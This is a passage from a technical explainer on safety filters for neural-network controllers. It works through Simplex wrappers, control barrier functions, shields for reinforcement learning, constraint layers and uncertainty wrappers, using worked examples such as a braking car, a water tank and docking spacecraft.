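The passengers in this car go from accelerating to emergency braking in an instant. An unlatched wrapper would be worse because it would release the brakes after half a second, when the car is slow enough to accelerate for another tenth of a second and still stop in time. The car would then accelerate and brake hard again with 6 centimetres of margin. Hobbs and colleagues call this repeated switching chatter and note that it can wear out the machinery.

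A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. It is a measure of margin, such as *h*, with a rule about how fast the margin may shrink. For the car, if *u* is the acceleration, the distance shrinks at *v* and the stopping distance grows at *vu*/*a*. The margin therefore changes at the rate

d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/*a* = −*v*(1 + *u*/*a*)

To keep the car in the safe set, it is enough that *h* doesn't fall when it reaches zero. But a rule that applies only at exactly zero gives no warning. The barrier condition therefore applies everywhere in the safe set and tightens as the margin shrinks:

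d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The designer chooses the positive number α. With α = 1 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 20 metres per second when it is 20 metres, and by at most 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre. Substituting the car's rate of change gives

−*v*(1 + *u*/*a*) ≥ −α*h*, and therefore *u* ≤ *a*(α*h*/*v* − 1)

At 60 metres and 20 m/s, the largest permitted acceleration is 5 × (1 × 20/20 − 1) = 0. The filter changes the network's proposed +2 m/s² to 0, and the car holds a steady speed. As the margin shrinks, the limit becomes negative and the filter starts to brake. If the network keeps proposing +2, the car is braking at about 3 m/s² after one second. The limit can't fall below −*a* while *h* is positive, so the filter never has to brake harder than 5 m/s², which the brakes can always deliver.

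+2 was not yet dangerous when the barrier filter changed it to 0. The Simplex wrapper accepted +2 for another 0.6 seconds and still stopped the car, and the barrier filter would also have accepted it with α = 1.4 or more. The larger α is, the later and more abruptly the filter intervenes. Both small and large values are safe under the theory's assumptions, so the choice depends on how much interference people will tolerate.

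The choice of *h* matters more. Its formula has to include the stopping distance, because the command acts on the speed first and on the position only later. If *h* were just the distance *d*, the condition would be −*v* ≥ −α*d*, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so no command could change whether the car meets it at that instant. At 30 metres, 20 m/s and α = 1, the car would satisfy this condition although it could no longer avoid the wall.

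### The smallest correction in general

Most machines take several commands at once, such as steering and acceleration. There may then be many ways to satisfy the barrier condition, and the filter has to choose one. It usually solves this problem at every step:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*ₙ‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*, with *u* within the machine's limits

where *u*ₙ is the network's command and *u* is the command that the machine receives. If the network's command already meets the condition, the answer is to leave it alone. Otherwise the answer is the nearest command that does.

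For many machines, including cars and aircraft in common models, the commands enter the equations of motion linearly. The condition is then a linear inequality in *u*, and the problem is a quadratic program, a standard type that computers can solve in real time. If the commands have no limits, there is even a formula, which Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give. Let *s* be the value of d*h*/d*t* + α*h* under the network's command, and let *g* be the amount by which d*h*/d*t* changes per unit of command. If *s* is negative, the correction is

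−*s* × *g*/‖*g*‖²

For the car, *s* = −28 + 20 = −8 and *g* = −20/5 = −4. The correction is 8 × (−4)/16 = −2, which changes the command from +2 to 0, as before. With several commands, *g* is a list of numbers, and the correction is largest for the commands that restore the margin fastest.

Real machines have limits, and a program with limits may have no solution. The designer therefore has to prove in advance that every state in the safe set has at least one permitted command that meets the condition. For the car, full braking always meets it. The proof is harder with several rules, because each rule adds an inequality and two inequalities may conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, a boundary it must stay inside. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, which can mean crossing the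 geofence. A single filter that considered both dangers might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would take longer and cost more to build.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hsu, Hu and Fisac described these designs in a common form, which Wang and colleagues restate. Every safety filter has a monitor, a fallback that can keep the system in a safe set, and an intervention scheme that determines what happens to a command that fails the monitor's check. Simplex switches to the fallback. A barrier filter instead replaces the command with the nearest acceptable one, and the fallback may never run as a separate program. The fallback still matters to the proof because its existence shows that an acceptable command is always available.

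Under the safety theorem for this form, the system never breaks the specification if it starts in the safe set, the fallback passes the monitor from every state in that set, and the filter rejects every command that fails the monitor. If the system is in the safe set now, its next state will be too, because any command it carries out has passed the monitor. The same reasoning applies to every later step. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it holds whether the network is excellent, broken or malicious.

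The version for barrier functions also requires the margin *h* to vary smoothly with the state, and its slope must not be zero where *h* is zero. The filtered command must be locally Lipschitz in the state, which rules out jumps and limits how steeply the command can vary. According to Wang and colleagues, designers typically need extra conditions to ensure that the solution of the quadratic program is continuous.

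Both versions describe a mathematical system, so the guarantee holds for a real car only if several things are true of the car and its surroundings.

The monitor's model of the dynamics must be correct. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s. At 60 metres from the wall, the monitor still calculates a margin of 20 metres, but the car would hit the wall at 10 m/s even if it braked at once.

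The checker needs accurate measurements. The latched Simplex wrapper stopped the car 2.7 metres from the wall, so a sensor that overestimated the distance by 3 metres would have caused a crash. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers receive the full state of the system, but note that software can often reconstruct a missing part of it from earlier readings, though with errors.

The fallback must be available whenever the monitor triggers it. Here, the brakes must work, and the wrapper must be able to apply them even if the network's computer crashes. The network must also have no way to operate the car except through the wrapper.

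The wrapper must check and respond before the car leaves the safe set, which happens after 0.69 seconds at the network's acceleration of 2 m/s². If the wrapper took a full second to respond, the margin would be −9.4 metres. A car that is safe at every check can also be unsafe between checks. At 20 m/s, it travels 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so a simulation that tests its position only at those intervals could miss a collision with a post.

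Engineers can relax some of these assumptions by planning for bounded errors. If they know that braking always lies between 4 and 5 m/s², they can calculate the margin with 4. The Simplex wrapper would then start braking earlier, after 0.3 seconds instead of 0.6, but the guarantee would hold for any braking in that range. It would fail if ice reduced braking below 4 m/s².

*Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate monitor that checks the model itself by comparing the machine's observed motion with the motion the verified equations allow. If the car slows at 2.5 m/s² when the equations require at least 4 m/s², the monitor reports that the proof no longer applies. This report is useful only if it arrives while the car can still stop on the wet road. Lin and colleagues left this monitor out of their own experiments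 and assumed that the model was accurate to within a set tolerance.

As with the insulin cap, the guarantee covers only the written rule. A wrapper that keeps a car from hitting a wall may brake so hard that a lorry hits the car from behind. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should add to people's existing confidence in the main controller and can't make up for a lack of it.

### Where the safe set comes from

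The car's safe set can be written in one line of algebra because two numbers describe the car's state. According to Wang and colleagues, there is no universal formula for building a barrier function. One systematic method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, divides the possible states into a grid and calculates, for each starting point, how far from failure the best possible control could keep the system. On a small simulated race track, where five numbers describe a car's position, heading, speed and turning rate, the method finds a safe area that shrinks away from the track's edges as the car goes faster.

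The drawback is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. With 100 values per variable, two variables require 10,000 points and five require 10 billion. For larger systems, Wang and colleagues prefer methods that train a neural network to represent the margin. This makes part of the monitor opaque, so people would have to verify separately that states with a positive margin are safe.

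A wrapper can also avoid storing the safe set. Whenever the network proposes a command, the wrapper simulates that command followed by the fallback. It accepts the command if the simulation obeys the rules throughout and ends in a condition known to be safe indefinitely. A car could stop at the side of the road, an aeroplane could circle over clear ground, and a spacecraft could enter an orbit that never crosses another spacecraft's path.

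Hobbs and colleagues call this the implicit approach, and they call using a precomputed safe set the explicit approach. The implicit approach works better in changing surroundings, because engineers only have to update the simulation. But it needs more computing while the machine is running, and its predictions become more sensitive to errors the further ahead they extend.

### Returning control to a retrained network

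Classic Simplex protects the machine, but after one bad command from the network, the baseline controller that takes over may never get the machine to its destination. If the wrapper then returns control to the network, the network may issue the same bad command again.

The Neural Simplex architecture of Phan and colleagues retrains the network while the baseline controller is in charge. The network keeps proposing commands, which the wrapper simulates but does not carry out. A learning algorithm adjusts the network using a large penalty for each unrecoverable command and a performance score for each of the others. The wrapper returns control to the network when the machine is well clear of the switching boundary, or when a simulation shows that the network won't trigger another switch soon. The safety proof still holds after retraining because it does not depend on the network.

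Phan and colleagues tested the design on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needed 0.2 metres to brake. The wrapper added a safety distance of 0.2 metres and another 0.01 metres for gaps between the sensors, so at top speed it took over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The network got control back at 0.81 metres. The difference between the two distances prevents rapid switching.

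The wrapper took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and made about 71,000 retraining updates. The researchers then tested the network without the wrapper from 1,000 starting points. After retraining, the number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less. The 8 remaining failures mean the network still needed the wrapper. The obstacles were also in the same places during training and testing, so the test did not measure how well the network would handle other layouts.

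Phan and colleagues ran their second test on a simulated artificial pancreas, where the fallback was to switch off the insulin pump. Because insulin keeps acting after delivery, the wrapper had to intervene while switching off the pump could still keep glucose from falling below 4 millimoles per litre. They deliberately undertrained the network, which then reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After only 61 updates, it did so in none. The improvement might be smaller for a network that someone would actually use, since this one started out so poor. The guarantee covers low glucose but not high glucose.

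### Doing without a verified fallback

It can be as hard to prove that a fallback is safe as to build the rest of the system. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking each of the fallback's plans when it is needed. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical equipment.)

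In the car example, the network outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second. An unverified baseline controller adds a plan for what follows, such as braking fully until the car stops. The wrapper simulates the whole sequence and finds that the car would stop 17 metres from the wall, so it stores the plan and carries out the first command. If the baseline controller's next plan would make the car hit the wall, or no plan arrives in time, the wrapper follows the stored plan and brakes.

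The safety theorem for this design assumes that the wrapper starts with a permanently safe plan and replaces it only with another permanently safe plan. The wrapper therefore always has a plan that works from the current state, so both controllers can be wrong without endangering the car. Safety still depends on the simulation and the model behind it. Mehmood and colleagues also suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware, so that they can't crash the computer that does the checking.

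A wrapper could satisfy the safety theorem by rejecting every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about transparency. They use the word to mean that the wrapper doesn't interfere with the network, not that people can read the wrapper. The network keeps full control under three conditions: all its commands are recoverable, the baseline controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the wrapper accepts every safe plan. Real baseline controllers won't always meet the second condition, so some unnecessary interventions are likely.

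In one simulation, 12 robots had to cross a circle without coming within 1.7 units of each other. The wrapper rejected the proposed plans ten times, and all the robots reached their targets with a minimum separation of 1.724. In a test with seven robots, a check that allowed for errors in the sensors or the model took at most about 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

The other simulations involved groups of F-16 aircraft that flew towards each other across a circle. The baseline controller was a set of neural networks that approximates a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two-aircraft encounters. With three aircraft and the networks alone, two aircraft came within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Adding the wrapper, which required a separation of 1,500 feet, raised the minimum to 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept the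 aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart but made them take large detours. The wrapper allowed much straighter routes, with a minimum separation of 1,600 feet.

Mehmood and colleagues also tried 15 aircraft. The networks alone caused a collision, but with the wrapper the aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart. They circled the centre as if on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to. The result is impressive for a system whose state consists of 240 numbers, far too many for a grid. But a margin of half a foot over the 1,500-foot limit is meaningful only in a simulation where the model of the aircraft is exact.

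The checks could also be too slow. The software simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time, so simulating 15 aircraft one after another, a minute ahead, would take about 16 seconds. The aircraft needed a new command every two seconds. Faster code or parallel processors would help. A late check isn't dangerous in this design, because the wrapper uses the stored plan, but if every check were late, the aircraft would never reach their destinations.

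### Reducing unnecessary intervention

Lin and colleagues reduce interventions by accepting a weaker guarantee for short periods. They simulated a racing car driven by a neural network and ran two checks on each command. The long-term check tests whether the car can still reach its next waypoint at an acceptable speed, using conditions that a theorem-proving program derived in advance. The short-term check calculates every position the car might reach in the near future and compares them with the obstacles and track edges.

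If a command fails only the long-term check, the network stays in control while the wrapper keeps track of a state from which the car could satisfy both checks again. If the short-term check fails, the fallback steers towards that state. This avoids braking for small deviations from the planned path. But this recovery is less certain than full braking in front of a wall, because the wrapper finds recovery states by sampling possible commands and may not find one. A larger sample makes finding one more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

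Another cause of unnecessary intervention is that many wrappers use the fallback to judge the network. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car in a clear lane. Its fallback is to move to an empty lane further over, but another car is driving in the lane between. Going straight is safe, but two of the three filters compared in the paper still made the lane change, because they judged safety by whether the fallback would work if it started almost immediately.

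All three filters simulate a known fallback:

- Model Predictive Shielding checks whether the fallback could take over safely after one more time step of the main controller, and switches to the fallback if it couldn't.
- A backup control barrier function corrects the command so that an immediate switch to the fallback remains safe.
- The gatekeeper filter tries many possible handover times and lets the main controller continue if any of them works.

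Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the main controller alone in every state where Model Predictive Shielding does, as long as gatekeeper's search includes the next time step. It may also do so in other states. A similar result holds for backup barrier functions, with exceptions at the boundary of the states where that filter is inactive.

They then ran five trials of the highway scene and five of a robot in a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed, and the robot could hide in a pocket at the side.

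| Result in simulation | Backup barrier function | Model Predictive Shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time under the main controller, hallway | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Reached the goal, hallway | No | No | Yes |
| Time under the main controller, highway | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Reached the goal, highway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average computing time, hallway | 10.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 10.9 ms |

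With the first two filters, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once, then left when it could complete the journey. Kim and colleagues ran gatekeeper's simulations in parallel, which cut its computing time in the hallway to 1.3 milliseconds without changing the robot's behaviour.

The team ran only five trials of each scene, and the main controllers were conventional programs rather than neural networks. Dimitra Panagou, a member of the team, also helped develop gatekeeper. The estimated size of the advantage depends on these trials, though the theorem about Model Predictive Shielding doesn't. The advantage would probably vary with the fallback, since a poor fallback shrinks the set of states from which any of these filters can recover.

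Gatekeeper also has to predict more, because it must simulate the main controller as well as the fallback. In both scenes, it approved an average of six seconds of driving before a handover. On a real motorway, the driver in the next lane could change lanes in that time. The filter would then have to detect the change and repeat its search while the fallback could still work.

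## What happens when constraints are imposed during learning?

A program that learns to drive by reinforcement learning will usually hit many walls first. Engineers can subtract reward for each crash, or put a filter between the learning program (the agent) and the car. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) calls the penalty a soft constraint, because it only encourages safe behaviour, and the filter a hard constraint, because it changes the agent's actions. Probabilistic constraints, which cap the chance of a violation, lie between the two. The safety proofs for Simplex and barrier filters assume nothing about the network, so they also cover one that is still learning. But a filter changes the experience the agent learns from. The agent may learn to stay away from walls, or it may learn to drive straight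 at them because the filter always brakes.

### Computing a shield for a water tank

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues automatically compute a filter, which they call a shield, from a written rule and a rough model of the environment. Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never run dry or overflow. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The agent's task is to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance.

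The engineers first write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every moment" and X means "one second later":

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The last part requires that if the valve is open now and closed one second from now, it is still closed two and three seconds from now. The full rule has a fourth part, which sets the same requirement for opening.

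The model of the tank is coarse. It divides the water level into 100 bands of one litre. The level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second, net of outflow, when the valve is open, and falls by 0 to 1 when it is closed. The model contains no probabilities and nothing about heating.

Software then combines the rule and the model into a game. The agent chooses the valve setting, and the environment chooses the flows, which may be the worst that the model allows. The game has 602 states, of which 600 combine one of the 100 levels with one of six valve conditions. There are six conditions because the valve can be open or closed and may have to stay that way for two more seconds, one more second or not at all. One of the other two states represents a broken rule, and the other represents behaviour that the model rules out.

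To find the safe set, the software works backwards from failure. The highest level the game permits is 99 litres.

1. If the valve is open and must stay open for one more second, 2 litres could arrive. Any level above 97 is therefore unsafe.
2. If the valve must stay open for two more seconds, any level above 95 is unsafe, because after one second the tank could be above 97 with a second still to go.
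3. If the valve is closed and free to open, opening it at any level above 93 could put the tank above 95 with two seconds to go. The software forbids opening there, but the state itself is safe because the valve can stay closed.

The same reasoning applies at the bottom of the tank. Closing the valve could lower the level by 3 litres over three seconds, and the lowest permitted level is 1 litre, so the software forbids closing the valve when the level is below 4 litres. After that, nothing is left to remove. The finished shield is a table that permits, in each remaining state, exactly the actions that cannot lead out of the safe set.

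The table keeps the tank within its limits from the agent's first random attempt onwards, as long as the tank starts in the safe set, the level sensor is accurate, the valve responds to commands, and the real tank never does anything the model excludes. For example, if a faulty supply delivered 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if the action could lead to a violation of the rule in some environment that fits the model. But the real environment may be milder than the worst case the model allows. If the inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres a second, the level could reach only 98.5 litres after the valve was opened at 94. Opening it would be safe, but the shield would still forbid it. A coarser model is easier to write but makes the shield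 forbid more safe actions.

A shield of this kind can only enforce rules whose violation shows up at a definite moment. It cannot enforce "the tank eventually refills", because it is never too late to refill the tank. Engineers can solve this by setting a deadline. In *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues use two connected tanks and require that if the level in the right-hand one falls below 0.12 metres, it must return to 0.3 metres within 30 time units.

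### Listing the permitted actions or correcting the chosen one

The shield can apply its table before or after the agent chooses, and a longer version of the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) describes both. If the shield acts before, it gives the agent a list of permitted actions. With the valve closed and 95 litres in the tank, the list contains only "stay closed". The agent never tries to open the valve there, so it is never rewarded or penalised for it. If somebody later removes the list, nobody can predict from the agent's training whether it will open the valve at 95 litres.

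In the second arrangement, the agent chooses to open the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps it closed. Suppose this earns 3 points. The agent records 3 points for keeping the valve closed, because that is what happened, but the engineers have to decide what it should record for opening it. They might record a penalty of −10, so that the agent learns to prefer keeping it closed. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee the agent will never choose unsafe actions. If the engineers instead record the same 3 points for opening, the two actions look equally good, and the agent has no reason to avoid the one that could flood the room. With either method, the shield has to stay in place after training.

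Correction also works for an agent that has finished learning, and the agent doesn't need any information about the shield. An agent can also submit several actions in order of preference. The shield carries out the first safe one, and the agent can update its estimates for the rejected actions at the same time.

Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded agents usually learned faster. A simulated car without a shield was still crashing at the end of the test, while the shielded car never crashed. In a water tank task, all the agents found the best way to save energy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. Computing each shield took less than seven seconds. In a grid world with a moving obstacle, a robot found the best route only if it ranked three actions and received no penalty for those the shield rejected. Penalties can therefore make an agent too cautious. The shields stayed on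 in these experiments, so the results don't show how the shielded agents would have behaved without them.

### Do agents come to depend on the filter?

To find out, researchers have to train an agent with a filter and then test it without one. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) did this by training 880 agents, using two learning algorithms, four types of filter and several ways of rewarding the agent. They repeated each combination with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine an agent's starting weights and random choices, and tested each agent 100 times.

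One task was to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright. In the others, a spacecraft moving in two or three dimensions started 100 to 150 metres from another and had to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforced a speed limit that tightened as the spacecraft got closer. The table gives results for one learning algorithm and one filter, which simulates a fallback as in the implicit approach. "Penalty" means the agent lost reward whenever the filter intervened during training.

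| Training with the filter | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Average reward, on | Average reward, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, no penalty | 100% | 100% | 988 | 988 |
| Pendulum, penalty | 100% | 100% | 988 | 988 |
| 2D docking, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 2.0 | −22.4 |
| 2D docking, penalty | 73% | 46% | 1.8 | −18.0 |
| 3D docking, no penalty | 50% | 44% | −33.3 | −23.5 |
| 3D docking, penalty | 89% | 92% | 2.0 | 2.1 |

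The pendulum agents had learned the task and didn't need the filter. The two-dimensional docking agents clearly needed it, and the penalty reduced their dependence without eliminating it. In three-dimensional docking, the agents trained with a penalty did just as well without the filter. Two agents whose training differed only in the random seed could also differ in whether they needed the filter. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" depend on the filter. They did not test how the size of the penalty affects this dependence.

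The filter did not guarantee success even when it was on. Its speed limit was 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for every metre of distance, which comes to 0.24 at 20 metres. A spacecraft could therefore obey the limit and still enter the docking region at more than 0.2 metres per second, which the test counted as a crash.

The agents that performed best without a filter had usually trained without one and lost reward for each actual violation. That may be the better way to train in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. If the agent has to learn on real equipment, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a filter and penalizing the agent when the filter intervenes. The most effective filter was a Simplex type with a precomputed safe set. They think it worked best because it intervenes only at the last moment, which leaves the agent more room to explore.

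They also tried to replicate published studies of safe learning methods, and found that some had given the safe agents easier starting positions or tuned only the safe method's settings. Under equal conditions, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

In Phan and colleagues' rover, the network itself became safer by learning from simulations of the commands that the wrapper rejected. Hamilton and colleagues planned to test this method next.

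*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares results with and without the filter and its penalty on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a quadrotor drone. The network chooses each command and how long to wait before the next, and longer waits are better because they require less communication. Without the filter and penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for the pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for the cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for the drone. One measure of deviation from the target state doubled for the cart and tripled for the drone.

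These results support using a filter, but they don't show that the networks had learned to be safe. The experiment removed the filter and the penalty together, so it can't separate their effects. *Learning When to Act* also describes the filter as a safety floor that the network can exploit after training, so the network is meant to depend on it. In another pendulum test, with a fixed waiting time, the filter overrode the network on 80.6% of steps. With overrides that frequent, a good score would mostly reflect the quality of the fallback.

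### Blending the two actions

A hard correction can also slow learning. Suppose a car is so close to a wall that the filter will brake at 5 m/s² whether the network proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² or at 1. Both proposals produce the same braking and the same reward, so the agent can't learn that one was less dangerous than the other. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replace the sudden switch with a weighted average:

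executed action = (1 − λ) × network's action + λ × safe action

The weight λ is 0 where there is little risk and rises to 1 as the risk grows. At λ = 0.5, a proposal of +2 and a safe action of −5 give −1.5, while a proposal of +1 with the same safe action gives −2. The agent can now learn from the difference. The blend also reduces the random variation that the agent adds to its actions to explore, so it experiments less near danger.

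To choose λ, Cao and colleagues use the average and the spread of the safety margin that the network's actions would produce. Suppose the average margin is 1, the standard deviation is 1, and the safe action would give a margin of 3. The designer wants the margin to stay positive even two standard deviations below the average, but 1 − 2 is −1. The smallest sufficient weight is

λ = (2 × 1 − 1)/(3 − 1 + 2 × 1) = 1/4

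With this weight, the average margin rises to 1.5 and the standard deviation falls to 0.75, so two standard deviations below the average is 0.

This constraint is probabilistic, so if the margins follow a normal distribution, about 2% of actions will still fail the safety check. The formula also assumes the margin changes linearly between the two actions. Designers can add a hard check to catch individual bad actions, though that brings back some of the sudden switching. Cao and colleagues report that their method was as safe as standard filters in simulation, and they used it to train a physical cart-pole. The safe action remains part of the finished controller, so the method doesn't produce a network that is safe on its own.

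### A filter made from a neural network

The filter in *ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) is itself a neural network, but its designers can prove what it does. They wanted to keep a vehicle at least a set distance from one stationary round obstacle. They started with a barrier function for a simplified vehicle, the kinematic bicycle model, that requires more room when the vehicle faces the obstacle. With a safety radius of 4 metres and one of their parameter settings, a vehicle heading straight for the centre of the obstacle has to stay about 7.7 metres away from it, while one heading directly away may be as close as 4 metres.

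A verification program then checks that a safe steering angle exists for every direction the vehicle might face. Finally, a second program builds the network from straight-line segments that stay between the limits of safe steering. This program sets the network's weights to satisfy the rule, so compliance doesn't depend on the network learning the rule from examples. The filter corrects only the steering and can't brake, because the barrier function doesn't include speed.

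Ferlez and colleagues tested the filter on cars in a driving simulator, with individual pedestrians as obstacles. It reduced collisions by 99.4% to 100%. The proof covers the bicycle model, not the simulator's four-wheeled cars, so the few remaining collisions don't contradict it. Controllers trained without the filter earned 28% less reward over the same number of attempts. This suggests the filter made training more efficient, but it doesn't show whether controllers trained with the filter could drive safely without it.

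### Rules built into the model

Engineers can also design a model so that it cannot break a rule. Melanoma is a type of skin cancer, so a network that estimates the probability of each should never rate melanoma as more likely than skin cancer. Suppose it calculates 0.3 for skin cancer and 0.5 for melanoma. A final layer can replace the probability of skin cancer with the larger of the two numbers, so that the network reports 0.5 for both. PiShield, a software package, adds similar layers for requirements written as logical formulas or linear inequalities.

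This network's outputs cannot contradict each other, whatever the photograph or the weights, because the larger of two numbers is never smaller than either of them. A dermatologist can be certain of this without knowing why the network calculated 0.5 for melanoma. But the guarantee covers only how the two numbers relate, and both may be wrong.

Such a layer can hide mistakes from the training process, much as a shield can. Suppose the patient has a skin cancer that isn't melanoma, so training should raise the 0.3 and lower the 0.5. A common measure of error is

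−ln(reported probability of skin cancer) − ln(1 − reported probability of melanoma)

The 0.3 no longer affects what the network reports, so training doesn't change it. Raising the 0.5 slightly would improve the answer about skin cancer but worsen the answer about melanoma by the same amount, so training doesn't change that either, and the network learns nothing from this patient. Engineers can avoid this problem by changing the error measure or by adding the layer only after training.

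The effect on accuracy depends on how the layer corrects the numbers. Instead of taking the larger number for both, it could move them to the nearest pair that satisfies the rule, which is 0.4 and 0.4. If the rule is a linear inequality and the true answer obeys it, this kind of correction never increases the distance from the truth. For a healthy patient, whose true values are both 0, it reduces the sum of the squared errors from 0.34 to 0.32. Taking the larger number enforces the same rule but raises the sum to 0.5.

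Another built-in property is monotonicity, which means that the output never falls when a chosen input rises. A bank might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score, if everything else stays the same. One way to ensure this is to calculate the score as a sum of terms of the form

*w* × tanh(*v* × income + *g*(all other inputs))

where each term has its own *w*, *v* and *g*, and no *w* or *v* is negative. The function tanh rises whenever its input rises, so every term either rises with income or stays the same, and so does the sum. Each *g* can be a huge neural network that nobody understands. To confirm the property after retraining, an auditor only has to check that the formula is unchanged and that none of the *w*s and *v*s is negative.

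A monotonicity constraint reduces accuracy if the real relationship isn't monotonic. Suppose that 80% of low earners, 90% of middle earners and 84% of high earners repay their loans, in groups of equal size. The closest estimates that never fall as income rises are 80%, 87% and 87%, which are off by 3 percentage points for both middle and high earners. But if the dip among high earners appears in the bank's records only by chance, the constraint may make predictions about new applicants more accurate.

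The phrase "if everything else stays the same" also limits what the bank can promise. Suppose another input is the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. A pay rise lowers this ratio, and an unconstrained *g* might then lower the score. An applicant could therefore lose points for earning more, even though the model satisfies the requirement exactly. The bank could prevent this by removing the ratio from the inputs, or by also requiring that the score never rise when the ratio does.

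## How can a wrapper tell when a model's output should not be trusted?

The wrappers described so far compare a model's output with a written rule, such as a dose limit or a stopping distance. Now suppose a car's camera photographs a road sign and a neural network reads it as a 50 km/h limit. The car needs the network because nobody can write a rule for telling which readings are right. A wrapper can still estimate how often the network is wrong in similar conditions. If the estimate is too high, the car can ignore the reading, slow down or switch to a fallback.

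Many networks report a confidence score with each answer. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) warns that these scores may be too optimistic if they come from the data developers used to build the model. It adds that predicting an error may require different information from the task itself. For example, a rain sensor can help in judging how far to trust a model's reading of a sign, even though it can't help read the sign.

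### Sorting situations by their error rate

The uncertainty wrapper, which Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced, treats the network as a black box and estimates its error rate from outside. It allows for three causes of error: the network has limits even on good images, the image may be poor, and the car may be somewhere its developers never intended. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how engineers build one:

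1. They choose readable factors that might affect accuracy, such as rain or dirt on the lens, and a way to measure each.
2. They run the network on labelled images and record which answers are wrong. A program then builds a decision tree, which splits the images by one factor at a time into groups with similar error rates. One group might contain sharp daylight images taken in dry weather.
3. They run the network on fresh images that represent the intended use and count the errors in each group. From each count they calculate an upper bound on that group's error rate.

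On the road, the wrapper measures the same factors, follows the tree to a group and reports that group's bound. A separate scope check tests whether the car is in the intended area, for example by comparing its GPS coordinates with a map.

Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, show what this wrapper might report for one 50 km/h sign at a confidence of 99.99%. In Mannheim in dry weather, the error rate is below 0.2%. In the same place with 7 millimetres of rain an hour, it is below 1.7%. In New York, outside the intended area, it is below 100%, which is no assurance at all. Developers can't collect a representative sample of everything outside the intended area, so Kläs and Sembach assume that the network is never correct there. If *s* is the probability that the car is within scope and *u* is the group's bound, then

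error rate ≤ 1 − *s*(1 − *u*)

With *u* = 0.2% and *s* = 95%, the result is 5.2%. A slight doubt about the location therefore matters more than heavy rain.

### What the bound means for one group

Suppose the group of sharp, dry, daylight images contains 1,000 independent test cases, and the network read every one correctly. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in 1,000 cases is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

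(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

If the true rate were higher than that, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one error. A single error among the 1,000 cases would raise the bound to about 0.47%. Higher confidence also requires more data. At 99.99% confidence, a bound of 0.2% requires about 4,600 cases without an error.

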